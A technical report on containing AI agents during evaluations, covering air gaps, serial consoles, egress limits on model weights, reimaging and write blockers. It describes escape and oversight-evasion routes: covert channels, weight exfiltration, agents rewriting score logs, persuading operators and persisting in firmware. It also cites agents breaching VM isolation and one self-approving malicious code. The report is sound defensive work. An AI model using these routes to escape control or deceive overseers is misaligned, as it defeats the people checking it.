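No use of these channels outside the laboratory is publicly documented. In 2021, ESET knew of alleged sightings but of none that had been publicly analysed and confirmed, and the later campaigns by GoldenJackal and APT37 relied on drives. ESET concluded that defenders should block the methods attackers have actually used before theoretical ones. That seems right for most evaluations too, but an evaluator supplies the first precondition by putting hostile code on the isolated machine, so the defence depends mainly on denying the code a receiver.

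A device that can receive an agent's signals may already be nearby, even though the agent cannot place one there. In the heat experiments, the receiver was another computer, which used the temperature sensors on its own motherboard. Two tool hosts side by side could in principle act as sender and receiver if agents controlled both. A nearby connected machine or smartphone would be a greater concern, and smartphones were the receivers in many of the experiments. Evaluators can address much of this risk cheaply by choosing tool hosts without speakers, microphones or cameras, keeping phones out of the room, and leaving some distance between isolated machines and connected ones. Shielded rooms cost much more and do not block every kind of signal, so they make sense only where leaking a few hundred bits would be serious.

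### Where the gap has to go in an evaluation

An agent needs the model's output at every step. If the tool host is isolated but the model server is in an ordinary data centre, the network connection between them means the tool host has no air gap. For an air gap, the model server has to be inside it too. Evaluators who keep the server outside have to control the link and limit what it can carry.

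This requirement is awkward for outside testers, who often reach a developer's model over the internet. They can't air-gap such a test unless the developer gives them the weights or lets them run the test on its premises. The weights then share a closed network with the tool host, which runs hostile code. The air gap stops the weights from leaving over a network, but the model server still needs protection from the tool host, because anything that reaches the weights could try to alter them or copy them onto an outgoing drive.

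Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap also does nothing to protect the integrity of the tests or the systems that monitor them. An agent that controls an isolated machine can rewrite the log or the file that holds its score. The evaluator should therefore record commands and calculate scores on another machine, which the agent's code cannot write to except by returning results.

An air gap also does not separate two programs that are both inside it. If an evaluator runs two tasks in separate virtual machines on one isolated computer, only the hypervisor and the hardware beneath it keep them apart. OpenAI's red-team agents got past such barriers. Giving each task its own physical machine removes the shared processor, memory and disk through which Lampson's covert channels could run. An inspector can confirm the separation by tracing the cables.

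If all the tool hosts connect to one network switch, their separation depends on the switch's settings and firmware. A separate cable from each tool host to the harness avoids this, but all the tasks still share the harness and the model server. One agent might slow the model server with long requests, and another might notice the delay. Returning every response after a fixed time would hide most of that signal but slow the runs. Giving each task its own model server would remove it, but few evaluators could afford the accelerators.

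Tool hosts are cheap enough to make one machine per task realistic, but large evaluations will still have to reuse them. AISI's July evaluation had 122 runs, so with ten tool hosts, each machine would run twelve or thirteen agents in turn. Separate machines keep agents running at the same time apart, but each machine needs a reset between one agent and the next.

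## How much can pass through a serial-only console?

An evaluator who isolates a tool host still has to send it commands and read the results. A serial line can carry both without joining the machine to a network. Copying a large model's weights over the line would take years, but a short harmful message gets through in a couple of seconds.

### Two wires and no addresses

A serial line has one data wire for each direction, plus a shared ground wire. The sender transmits one character at a time as a sequence of high and low voltages. Between characters the wire rests at one voltage, and a change to the other marks the start of a character. Eight data bits follow, and a stop bit returns the wire to rest. The line has no wire for a clock signal, so the operator has to set both machines to the same speed beforehand.

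A serial line connects only two devices, so the characters need no addresses or routing, and the software can be small. A basic serial driver moves each character from the port into a queue, which can take only a few hundred lines of code. A network stack, the software that handles network traffic, has to interpret addresses, put packets back in order and track many connections at once. In a general-purpose operating system, it has hundreds of thousands of lines, which leaves far more room for a flaw that an attacker could use.

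The operator's computer can undo this advantage. Serial lines can carry network traffic, as they did for dial-up internet, so the tool host gets a slow network connection if the computer treats the incoming characters as network packets and forwards them. Some systems also offer a login prompt on their serial port. The operator should check that the computer does neither.

The speed limit also depends on the receiver at the operator's end. An agent with administrator rights can change the speed of the tool host's port, but a receiver fixed at 9,600 baud (here, bits per second) still reads at most 960 characters a second. Sending faster garbles the characters without adding capacity.

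### Consoles that only look serial

Many servers offer "serial over LAN", in which the management controller sends the server's serial output to an administrator over a network. The administrator sees the same text as on a physical serial line, but the machine now has a network connection. That connection runs through a component that can restart the server and often load software onto it, and management controllers have had serious flaws. An evaluator who wants a serial-only machine has to unplug the cable from the controller's network port. On some boards the controller can also use the server's ordinary network port, so that cable has to be unplugged too.

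A console server, which gathers the serial lines of many machines and makes them available over a network, raises a similar problem. The lines are physical, but the isolation of every machine depends on the console server's software. For a single tool host, a cable to one dedicated computer is simpler.

Many computers no longer have a serial port and need a USB adapter. The adapter belongs at the operator's end, with a true serial port on the tool host, because a USB cable that joins the two machines directly can carry much more than text.

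### The arithmetic

Each character takes ten bits on the wire: a start bit, eight data bits and a stop bit. A line at 9,600 baud therefore carries 960 bytes a second, and one at 115,200 baud carries 11,520. Both are common settings. The times below assume continuous transmission.

| What crosses the line | Size | At 9,600 baud | At 115,200 baud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.03 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
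| A message of 2,000 characters | 2 kilobytes | 2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| A long transcript | 10 megabytes | 2.9 hours | 14 minutes |
| A small model (8 billion weights at 4 bits each) | 4 gigabytes | 48 days | 4 days |
| The weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 33 years | 2.75 years |

A serial line therefore protects a large model's weights well but a small model's poorly, since the faster setting passes about a gigabyte a day and an evaluation can easily last four days. Compression also helps a thief, as the title of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) indicates. If a thief could shrink a terabyte of weights tenfold and keep the model useful, the time needed to copy them would fall from 2.75 years to about 100 days. An evaluator can lengthen that time by choosing the slower speed, or by disconnecting the cable when nobody is using it.

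The serial line does almost nothing to stop a short message. Two thousand characters are enough for a password, a small program or a persuasive letter. No practical reduction in speed would stop a message of that length, which would take a little over three minutes even at 10 characters a second.

By the same arithmetic, a serial line is fast enough for many tests. If an agent takes 500 steps and each command returns 4,000 characters, the output totals two megabytes, which takes about three minutes to send at 115,200 baud and 35 minutes at 9,600. The evaluator has to cut long outputs, though. A single command that returned 10 megabytes, Inspect's default limit, would hold up the run for 14 minutes even at the faster speed. Any large files a task needs have to be on the machine before the task starts.

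### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Developers have begun to limit bandwidth on model servers too, though at much higher speeds than a serial line. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold the weights. The company introduced them in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as part of its ASL-3 security standard, and considered them more experimental than its other measures. The weights are so large that a thief would have to send an unusual amount of data, which the security team could notice and block. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. The work had already helped the company detect attacks, because it had to find out how data was leaving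 its internal systems.

A data centre that serves customers cannot slow its connection to the speed of a serial line. If 10,000 people are each reading 100 characters a second, the servers have to send a megabyte a second. At that rate a terabyte would leave in under 12 days, so a limit at that rate works only if the defenders notice the theft in time. An evaluation with one agent and one reader needs so little output that its limit can be low enough to be safe even if nobody is watching.

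Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose a way to bring a whole research network closer to that position. Their draft, published in March, is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. It places the weights in "weight enclaves" inside an air-gapped network, and hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave. The limit is meant to be low enough to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". This assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs people need from them, and the draft requires other controls where that assumption fails.

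To stay under the limit, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them out, or sending only a plan for a weaker model to carry out. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge in the draft that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

Limiting the speed of a connection limits the total data sent only if the time is also limited. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) therefore considers limiting the total. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a defender who compresses outgoing text can set a stricter limit without cutting off legitimate users. The paper also suggests that the most capable model send no text and instead answer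 a limited number of questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends egress limits together with a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which every message leaving the model server must be a response to an incoming request. The rule would suit a serial console too. If the harness accepts only one result of limited length per command, the agent can't send more data between commands.

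Anthropic still uses its controls, but outsiders can't tell how strong they are. The company's February 2026 risk report listed them first among ten notable measures for protecting model weights, but gave no figure for the limit. It described the weights as "multi-terabyte". The controls were still among the ten in August, according to the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its reading of the later report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Together, the measures are meant to stop criminals and corporate spies. Anthropic said that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods.

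Anthropic has also considered whether a model might copy out its own weights. In an April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, it judged that its weight security, sandboxing and monitoring made any single attempt "somewhat unlikely to succeed", but it counted this as only a weak mitigating factor. It relied more on its finding that the model had no coherent hidden goals, and on its view that an escaped model would probably do limited harm.

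In 2025 Anthropic described the bandwidth controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, in case it eventually needed them. In its later safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, although it still planned to complete the first phase of that work. That judgment concerns a large company's development networks rather than a single tool host.

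### What the characters can still damage

Text from the serial line goes first to the operator's terminal program. The program displays ordinary characters, but it also responds to control sequences, which are strings of characters that move the cursor, change colours or clear the screen. An agent can use these to overwrite earlier lines, so the operator no longer sees what the machine originally sent. Some terminal programs have also had flaws that let incoming text run commands on the operator's computer.

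The simplest remedy is a small filter between the line and the terminal that passes only the 95 printable ASCII characters and the line break, and replaces everything else with a visible mark. The filter should be a separate program or device that does nothing else. It is meant to protect the terminal and hardly reduces the line's capacity, since each character can still carry about 6.6 bits, compared with 8 for an unrestricted byte.

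The operator can also replace the terminal program with a simple display that shows plain text and has no network connection. An agent that exploits a flaw in this display gains control of very little.

In an automated evaluation, the harness reads the text before any person does and has to find each command's result in it. Complicated formats need complicated parsing code, which is more likely to contain a flaw. Fixed formats are safer because the harness can reject anything that doesn't fit, such as a score that isn't exactly three digits, before interpreting it. The score can still be false, so the harness has to check the answer itself.

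Logs can cause harm weeks after a run, because an analyst may open a stored transcript in a web browser or an ordinary terminal without the filter that protected the original operator. It is best to store the filtered version for everyday use and keep the raw characters on an isolated machine. If the log store only appends what it receives, a data diode in front of it lets the tool host add to the log but not read or alter existing entries.

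The analyst may also give the transcript to another AI model to summarise or to check for misconduct. Plain text that is harmless to a terminal can contain instructions aimed at that model. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data screened for such instructions before it enters a secure network, but acknowledge that reliable detection remains an open research problem. A model that reads the logs should therefore have no tools or network access, and a person should treat its summary as something the agent may have influenced.

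### The reader as a channel

A model could persuade the person reading its output to plug in a cable or carry out a drive, which text on the serial line can't do directly. Writers on AI have long discussed this danger as the "AI box" problem, the question of whether people could safely confine a very capable AI that communicates with them only through text. A useful system needs an output that somebody reads. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that a perfectly sealed system would be pointless, because nobody could learn anything from it.

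Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested the idea informally in the 2000s. He played the AI in text conversations and tried to persuade volunteer gatekeepers to let him out. Some did, but he did not publish the conversations. Babcock and colleagues took this experiment and a later replication as evidence that containing an AI is difficult. The evidence is weak, because there were few participants and a gatekeeper who gave in released nothing dangerous. Babcock and colleagues also noted in 2017 that nobody had explored countermeasures or studied how an AI might get people to open a container by accident.

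The usual reply is to restrict what the AI can say. Babcock and colleagues credit their coauthor Yampolskiy with ways to limit communication so tightly that even a superintelligent system could not trick its operator. They also cite a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on the same subject. One proposal allows only a few yes-or-no questions and shuffles the answers before anyone sees them, so that the AI can't arrange them into a pattern. Twenty such answers carry at most 20 bits, less than three ordinary characters, which is too little for a persuasive argument.

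A single bit can still do harm if the reader acts on it. If an operator asks whether a program is safe to run and runs it because the answer is yes, the operator has given the AI control over that decision. Fixed questions are safest when the evaluator can check the answers independently, as with a puzzle whose solution is known. They are a poor way to discover behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. Babcock and colleagues classed this measure as "heavy containment" and expected researchers in a competitive field to find such measures too burdensome.

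They suggested cheaper measures for systems nearer to human level, including preventing an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. A thorough reset would partly prevent this. The evaluator also has to keep names, work schedules and details of the containment out of the task files, because an agent that knows who is reading can tailor its output to that person.

Adding reviewers makes persuasion harder. Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve any access to model weights, and a laboratory could apply the same rule to connecting a cable to an isolated machine or removing a drive from it. The benefit depends on how independent the reviewers are. If a message had a one-in-ten chance of persuading each of three people, and they judged it separately, it would persuade all three one time in a thousand. If they discussed it first, or shared a blind spot,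 the chance could be close to one in ten.

Approvals also have to come from real reviewers. In AISI's July incident, the agent that submitted the malicious code approved its own change from a second account, according to ai.rud.is. An agent behind a serial line can't open such an account, but it can write that a colleague has already approved a request. Reviewers should therefore confirm approvals with one another directly and ignore any that appear in the agent's output.

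## What does reimaging from reference media restore, and what does it miss?

Reimaging restores the part of a drive that the operating system can see. It leaves most of the machine's firmware unchanged and relies on that firmware to run. An evaluator who reimages a tool host properly can be fairly confident that the last agent's files are gone, but has to assume that the agent did not alter the remaining firmware or the parts of the drive that the operating system can't see.

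### The procedure step by step

The steps below prepare a tool host with one solid-state drive for its next agent. The evaluator carries out the first two steps before any agent uses the machine.

1. Make the reference image. The evaluator installs the operating system and tools on a clean machine, copies the drive's contents into a file and computes the file's digest. The digest will expose any later change to the image. It can't show that the image was clean to begin with, which depends on the machine that built it and on the software's publishers.
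2. Protect the image. It belongs on a medium that the tool host can't alter, such as a write-once disc or a drive behind a write blocker. The digest belongs somewhere else, because anyone who can change both can make them match.
3. Cut the power. The evaluator unplugs the machine and waits a minute or so. A simple restart can leave data in memory, and memory chips hold their contents briefly even without power. This step assumes that no battery preserves anything important, as one does in some storage controllers.
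4. Start from the reference medium. The start-up firmware runs first, finds the medium and loads a small installer from it. The evaluator assumes that this firmware is honest, meaning that nobody has altered it.
5. Overwrite the drive. The installer writes the image to the drive and fills the remaining space with zeros. This assumes that the drive carries out the commands it receives.
6. Verify the result. The installer reads the drive back and compares its contents with the recorded digest. It has to do this before the new system first starts, because an operating system changes its own files as soon as it runs. The check assumes that the installer is genuine and that the drive returns what it has actually stored.
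7. Remove the medium and restart. The start-up firmware now loads the new system from the drive, so the evaluator relies on it a second time.

The assumption about start-up firmware matters most. Altered firmware could change the installer while loading it, or leave the installer alone and change the operating system at the final restart. The check in step 6 could succeed in both cases. Repeating the procedure wouldn't help, since every attempt begins with the same firmware. An evaluator can move the drive to a separate clean computer for steps 5 and 6, so that the tool host's firmware isn't involved in writing or checking it. But the tool host still has to start from the drive afterwards, and its firmware could change the operating system then.

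A more ordinary mistake is to overwrite too little of the drive. Many imaging programs save time by copying only the parts of a disk that hold files. If a 40-gigabyte image is written to a one-terabyte drive this way, up to 960 gigabytes of the last agent's data could remain. The next agent could read that data if it has administrator rights, because it can then bypass the file system and read the drive directly. At 500 megabytes a second, overwriting the whole drive takes 33 minutes, compared with 80 seconds for writing the image alone. Overwriting a 64-gigabyte drive takes only about two minutes, so it makes sense to buy the smallest drive that the tasks allow.

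### Where state can remain

The table below covers typical server hardware. "Yes" means that the action clears whatever a program left in that place.

| Place | Cutting the power | Overwriting the disk | Replacing the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Yes, after a short wait | No | No |
| Visible disk space | No | Yes, if the overwrite covers all of it | Yes |
| Hidden and spare areas of the drive | No | Not reliably | Yes |
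| Drive firmware | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up firmware and its settings | No | No | No |
| Management controller | Working memory only | No | No |
| Network cards | Working memory only | No | No |
| Accelerators | Working memory only | No | No |
| Security chips, which store keys and counters | Working memory only | No | No |
| Network switches | Only if the evaluator unplugs them too, and then working memory only | No | No |
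| Shared services | No | No | No |

"Cutting the power" here means unplugging the machine, because switching it off leaves the management controller and often the network card on standby power.

An agent may not be able to write to every place in the table, because many components accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed. But if it did write something to a place in the lower rows, none of the three actions would reliably remove it. Operating systems routinely write to the start-up settings, for example to record which disk to start from, so an agent might be able to leave a short note there without altering any firmware. The evaluator should therefore compare these settings with a recorded copy between runs.

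Add-in cards can have direct access to main memory, so a card with altered firmware could tamper with a freshly installed operating system unless the machine restricts that access. *LO-PHI* (Spensky, Hu and Leach, 2016) describes using an add-in card to read a computer's memory while malware was running on it. The paper notes that computers traditionally had nothing to stop a card from reading or writing any part of memory, but that newer machines have a unit that can block this if the operator configures it properly.

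Evaluators can ask the manufacturer which components of a particular machine retain data. In *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) call the document that usually provides this information a "statement of volatility" and suggest consulting it before buying equipment. They warn that manufacturers may describe the same details differently. The statement covers only one machine, so it leaves out shared services such as OpenAI's package service.

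### Why flash drives complicate overwriting

A magnetic hard disk normally writes new data for an address over the old data. A flash drive can't, because it writes data in small units called pages but can erase only whole blocks, which typically contain 64 to 256 pages. To avoid erasing a block for every small change, the drive's controller writes the new version to an empty page and updates a map that links the computer's addresses to physical pages.

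For example, an agent might write a password to address 100, and the controller might store it in page 7. When the installer later writes zeros to address 100, the controller puts them in page 52 and maps address 100 to that page. Reading address 100 now returns zeros, but page 7 still holds the password until the controller erases the block containing that page.

In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) measured how much data remains after erasure. They filled drives with a recognisable pattern, applied an erasure method, took the drives apart and read the flash chips directly. Their reading device cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated a simpler one would cost $200. The drives contained 6 to 25% more flash than their advertised capacity. After storing 1,000 small files on one drive, they found up to 16 old copies of some files.

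The researchers also tested the drives' built-in erase commands, which should reach the spare flash as well. Of 12 drives, eight reported that they supported the standard command. One of those encrypted its data, so the researchers could not check the result. Of the other seven, four erased everything reliably. Two worked only if their firmware had recently restarted, though they correctly reported the failures. The last one reported success but left all the data in place, and a computer could still open its file system.

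Overwriting the whole drive twice was usually enough, but one drive still held about a gigabyte of old data after twenty passes. Every method for erasing individual files failed, leaving between 4% and 75% of the files' contents on the solid-state drives. Overwriting the free space a hundred times also left most of the deleted data. Current drives use the same kind of map, but their failure rates may be different.

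The paper distinguishes two levels of erasure that matter to an evaluator. After "logical" sanitization, ordinary commands no longer return the old data. After "digital" sanitization, nobody can recover it even with undocumented commands or altered drive firmware. The next agent can't take the drive apart, so a complete overwrite hides the old data from it, provided that the drive's firmware can be trusted. The drive that left a gigabyte in its spare flash would therefore be acceptable. An evaluator would have to reject the drive that falsely reported success, but would discover the problem immediately by reading the drive back.

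An evaluator who doubts the drive's firmware should replace the drive. No erase command helps, because the firmware itself carries out the command.

### What NIST means by clear, purge and destroy

NIST's guidance on erasing storage, Special Publication 800-88, deals with a related problem. Its purpose is to keep sensitive data from whoever gets the drive next. The current version, Revision 2, which Chandramouli and Hibbard published in September 2025, replaced one from 2014. It keeps the three established methods, which their draft of July 2025 defines as follows:

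| Method | What it has to achieve | Can the medium be used again? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Nobody can recover the data with simple techniques through the drive's normal interface | Yes |
| Purge | Nobody can feasibly recover the data even with the best laboratory techniques | Potentially |
| Destroy | The same protection as purge | No |

Clear usually means overwriting everything the user can address. The Chandramouli and Hibbard draft warns that this may miss data on flash drives. It also advises against the old practice of overwriting many times, sometimes in as many as 39 passes, which added very little protection. Purge uses the drive's own erase commands, or "cryptographic erase", in which an encrypting drive deletes its key and makes its stored data unreadable. Cryptographic erase can take a fraction of a second and also covers the spare flash. It doesn't protect data that was on the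 drive before encryption began, or data whose key somebody has copied.

The final text of NIST 800-88 leaves most of the technical detail to other documents, except on cryptographic erase, for which it has expanded guidance. According to NIST (2025), organisations should follow IEEE 2883 (an engineering standard for erasing storage), the NSA's specifications or a standard they have approved themselves. So if an evaluator says that a laboratory "follows 800-88", readers still don't know which commands the laboratory uses to erase storage.

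Under the draft, operators check that the erasure tool finished without errors, but they only have to inspect the drive's contents if their organisation requires it. That seems too weak for resetting a tool host, because one of the drives in the 2011 tests reported success after erasing nothing. Reading back a small drive takes only a few minutes, and it also confirms that the new image is intact.

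A purged drive may still be unsafe to reuse, because purging removes stored data but may leave changes that an agent made to the drive's firmware. Destroying the drive solves this problem only for that drive. The draft notes that one device can contain several kinds of storage that need different treatment, and gives the example of a desktop computer with a hard drive, motherboard and memory.

### Malware analysis on real machines

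For years, malware analysts have run suspicious programs to see what they do, then reset the machine before testing the next one. Most use virtual machines, but some malware detects these and hides its behaviour. Three research projects therefore built systems that ran malware directly on physical computers and restored the machines automatically afterwards.

*BareBox* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2011) restored a clean system without restarting the computer. It kept a copy of the clean system's memory in a reserved part of the same computer's memory and redirected all disk changes elsewhere. After each run, a tiny second operating system took control, copied the saved memory back and discarded the disk changes. It also turned some devices off and on to clear their state. In tests, the researchers deleted system files, changed the disk's partitions and installed a malicious driver, and BareBox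 reversed all of these changes.

*BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) replaced each computer's local disk with a volume on a storage server. After each run, the server recreated the volume from a clean copy and the computer restarted. This was quicker than overwriting a local disk because the server only had to discard the changes.

LO-PHI came closest to ordinary reimaging. The computer booted over the network into Clonezilla, a disk-imaging program, which restored a saved copy of Windows to the local disk. Spensky and colleagues wrote that restoring the disk, booting the computer and copying its memory took up most of the time for each analysis.

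| System | Time | Samples | What it did not restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BareBox | About 4 seconds for a restore, or 9 with all devices | 42 in the main test, 100 in a speed test | Firmware, the graphics chip's memory and some device settings |
| BareCloud | No published figure | 110,005 | Firmware, which the paper does not discuss |
| LO-PHI | About 20 minutes for a whole analysis, including at least 3 minutes of running the malware | Thousands, on physical and virtual machines | Firmware in peripherals and onboard chips, which its threat model excludes |

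These projects are good evidence that a laboratory can reset physical machines often with little human work, and they give some idea of the delay. If a reset took 20 minutes, a tool host that ran twelve agents in turn would spend about four hours on resets, which is tolerable when each agent runs for several hours.

These three systems are much weaker evidence that nothing survived reimaging. None of them restored firmware. BareCloud detected changes by comparing each disk before and after a run, which would not show a change to the motherboard. Ordinary malware of that period also had little reason to attack the firmware of an analyst's computer, so a lack of visible problems would be little evidence that reimaging would remove everything left by a capable agent looking for somewhere to store data.

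Another weakness of BareBox as a model for AI evaluations is that it kept its clean copy in the same computer's memory, where malware that controlled the operating system's kernel could have corrupted it. Kirat and colleagues prevented this by blocking new drivers and studying only malware that ran with ordinary privileges. An evaluator who expects an agent to gain administrator rights can't rely on these restrictions and should keep the reference image off the machine.

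The projects also controlled the power differently. BareCloud restarted its computers through a remote management interface, like those that management controllers provide, so that interface had to stay connected. LO-PHI used a small external circuit board wired to the motherboard, mainly to work with many kinds of computer. The external board is the better model for an isolated tool host because the management controller's network port can stay unplugged. A remotely switched power outlet is simpler and also cuts standby power.

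### Machines without a disk

A tool host can run without a drive. It can load its operating system from a disc or a network and keep its working files in memory, where they are lost when the evaluator cuts the power. This removes the drive's visible space, spare flash and firmware from the inventory, but the start-up firmware, management controller and cards remain.

A write-once optical disc in a read-only drive is the simplest source. The drive cannot write to the disc, whatever software runs on the computer. The machine also needs no network, which suits an air-gapped tool host with a serial console. But a single-layer DVD holds only 4.7 gigabytes and takes about five minutes to read in full, and everything the agent installs has to fit in memory. The evaluator also has to trust the optical drive's own firmware.

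Booting machines over a network is more convenient for a large group, because the evaluator can update one image for all of them. But it connects each tool host to a storage server, and an agent with administrator rights can send that server any request, so the server itself has to keep the image read-only. If the tasks need disk space, the server can give each run a temporary volume and delete it afterwards, much as BareCloud did. If they don't, the evaluator can load the whole system into memory and unplug the network cable before the agent starts.

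### Rolling back a virtual machine

A virtual machine is the easiest kind of computer to reset. Its disk is usually a file, and its memory and start-up firmware are simulated, so the hypervisor can save their state as a snapshot and return to it. In the BareBox tests, returning to a snapshot took about four seconds with one product and six with another. Restarting a physical computer took at least 12 seconds, even without restoring its disk. Spensky and colleagues called snapshots trivial for virtual machines but an open problem for physical ones.

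Restoring a complete snapshot of a virtual machine also restores its simulated firmware, which ordinary reimaging can't do for real firmware. But a rollback restores only what is inside the virtual machine. If an agent has escaped, it may control the hypervisor that performs the rollback. Reimaging the physical machine replaces the hypervisor too, provided the agent hasn't compromised anything below it, such as the firmware.

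An evaluator can combine the two methods by running each agent in a virtual machine on its own tool host and reimaging the host between agents. The agent would then normally have to break through the hypervisor before it could try to alter real firmware, whereas an agent with administrator rights on a bare physical machine can try immediately. This protection is weaker if the evaluator gives the virtual machine direct control of a real device, such as an accelerator, because the agent can then send commands to that device without breaking through the hypervisor.

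## What do forensic write blockers guarantee?

A write blocker sits between a computer and a drive and is meant to guarantee that the computer can't change the data on the drive. This guarantee depends on the blocker's firmware and doesn't cover anything the drive does by itself. An evaluator can put a blocker between a reference drive and a machine that an agent has used, or between an agent's drive and the computer that copies it as evidence.

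### Why reading a drive can change it

Criminal investigators have to examine a seized drive without altering it, but starting a computer from the drive writes to it. In *Testing Write Blockers*, a talk about NIST's work on forensic tools, Lyle (2006) reported 967 write commands while Windows XP Professional started and 272 more while it shut down. Red Hat Linux 9 sent 1,351 between start-up and shutdown. An evaluator who attaches a reference drive to a used tool host risks the same accidental changes, and the machine may also contain code that tries to write to the drive.

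Some blockers are programs that run on the computer itself. Lyle described tests in which an early version of a Royal Canadian Mounted Police blocker let through the write command that common disk-copying programs used most. Later versions blocked it. An agent with administrator rights could probably switch such a program off, so an evaluator needs a blocker that is a separate device.

### How a blocker sorts commands

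A computer reads and writes a drive by sending it commands, and a hardware blocker checks each one before it reaches the drive. NIST's *Hardware Write Blocker Device (HWB) Specification* (2004), written for its Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme, sorts what the commands do into four categories:

| Category | What it contains | What the blocker does |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying | Writes, and anything that could lead to a change, alters the drive's settings or has no definition in the interface standard | Stops it |
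| Read | Requests for stored data | Returns the data |
| Information | Requests for facts about the drive, such as its size | Returns the answer |
| Other non-modifying | Harmless actions, such as putting the drive into an idle state | The manufacturer decides |

NIST fills the modifying category first, so doubtful operations should end up among those that the blocker stops.

A manufacturer can build the filter as a block-list or an allow-list. A block-list stops known write commands and passes everything else, so it will let through any write command added to the standard later. An allow-list passes only known safe commands, so a new kind of read may fail. An evaluator should prefer an allow-list, because a failed read is easier to notice than a write that gets through.

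Suppose code on the tool host tries to overwrite address 100 on a reference drive. The blocker discards the command but may still report success, because some operating systems lock up when they receive an error. A later read returns the old data, unless the operating system serves the read from its own memory. So a message that a file was saved doesn't show that the blocker failed. To check, the evaluator has to move the drive to another computer, compute a digest of its contents, and compare it with the recorded one.

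### The four requirements

In plain words, NIST requires the following of every hardware blocker:

1. It must never send the drive a modifying command, whether the computer asked for it or the blocker generated it.
2. When the computer asks for stored data, the blocker must return that data.
3. When the computer asks about the drive, the blocker must not change any fact that the computer needs to find the data. If it reported too few sectors, for example, a copying program might miss the end of the drive.
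4. It must report to the computer any error that the drive reports.

Only the first requirement protects the drive. The other three protect the copy, which could otherwise be incomplete without anyone noticing.

NIST also assumed a "non-hostile environment", in which the people in control use the blocker as intended. That assumption fits a police laboratory, where the main danger is an ordinary operating system writing to the drive automatically, but a tool host may contain code designed to send unusual commands.

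### What the tests found

To test a blocker, NIST's laboratory used one instrument to record the commands between the computer and the blocker, and another to record those between the blocker and the drive. Any command that appeared in both recordings had passed through the blocker.

The National Institute of Justice's *Test Results for Hardware Write Block Device* (2006) covers a blocker called FastBloc IDE, which met all four requirements and let through no command that could change users' files or the operating system's data. But it passed some unusual commands, including one that reprograms the drive's firmware. The testers noted that reprogramming could change how the drive behaves, but that the information needed to do it was specific to each model and not generally available. This lack of public information is less reassuring for an evaluator whose agent may be good at working out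 undocumented details.

In one test, the laboratory sent eight commands that read or set how much of the drive the computer can access. The blocker let six through, including some whose settings last only until the power goes off. NIST's definition of a modifying operation includes anything that changes how the drive presents itself, yet the testers recorded the expected result. A pass therefore meant that the stored files were safe, which is a narrower guarantee than the definition seems to require. Another blocker in Lyle's talk let through only 11 commands, not including the one for reprogramming firmware. An evaluator should read the list of permitted commands as well as the test result.

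Many laboratories check their own blockers by trying to save a file and format the drive, then looking for changes. Livelsberger (2012), in *An Alternate Methodology for Validating Hardware Write Block Devices*, pointed out that an operating system normally uses only one or two of the available write commands. The standards for ATA and SCSI, the two main command families of the time, listed 17 and 20 write commands, respectively. NIST therefore wrote a program that sends many different write commands, each to its own address on the drive. If the contents of an address change, the tester knows which command got through.

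Livelsberger tried this on three blockers from leading manufacturers. One of them let a less common write command through its USB connection, so a single sector kept changing. Its firmware dated from 2008, and the manufacturer has since fixed the flaw. Livelsberger saw little reason to worry, since every operating system he had tested used a different command. He also noted that the blocker reported the drive as read-only, and modern operating systems try not to write to read-only drives. An agent with administrator rights can bypass both protections by sending the less common command itself, so an evaluator should treat such a flaw as a failure.

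### Newer drives

NIST does not appear to have replaced the 2004 specification, which covers only the ATA, SCSI, USB and FireWire interfaces. Many current solid-state drives use NVMe, a newer interface with its own commands. NIST's *Hardware Write Block* (2017), a web page last updated in February 2026, refers readers to Federated Testing, a scheme in which laboratories download NIST's tests and run them on their own equipment. The laboratories can send their results to NIST for review and publication, according to a report on one such test (NIST, 2018).

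Some companies sell write blockers for NVMe drives. One is WiebeTech's *NVMe WriteBlocker*, which connects to the computer by USB. Forensics Wiki's *Write blockers* lists NVMe among the interfaces that NIST's programme tests. But a blocker can pass on one interface and fail on another, as Livelsberger's example shows, so a buyer should ask for a test report on the exact model, firmware version and connection type.

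### What a drive does by itself

A blocker controls only the commands that reach the drive. The 2004 specification excludes activity inside the drive that the interface can't control. This exclusion mattered little for magnetic disks, but a flash drive's firmware erases old blocks in the background.

In 2010 Graeme Bell and Richard Boddington published an experiment that made investigators take this problem seriously. They quick-formatted a flash drive, which removes the index of files but normally leaves their contents in place. Within minutes, the drive had irrecoverably erased everything. They confirmed the result with the formatted drive attached to a write blocker, so the computer could not have been sending the drive commands to erase the data. They suggested that the drive's firmware might read the file system's own records to find unused space.

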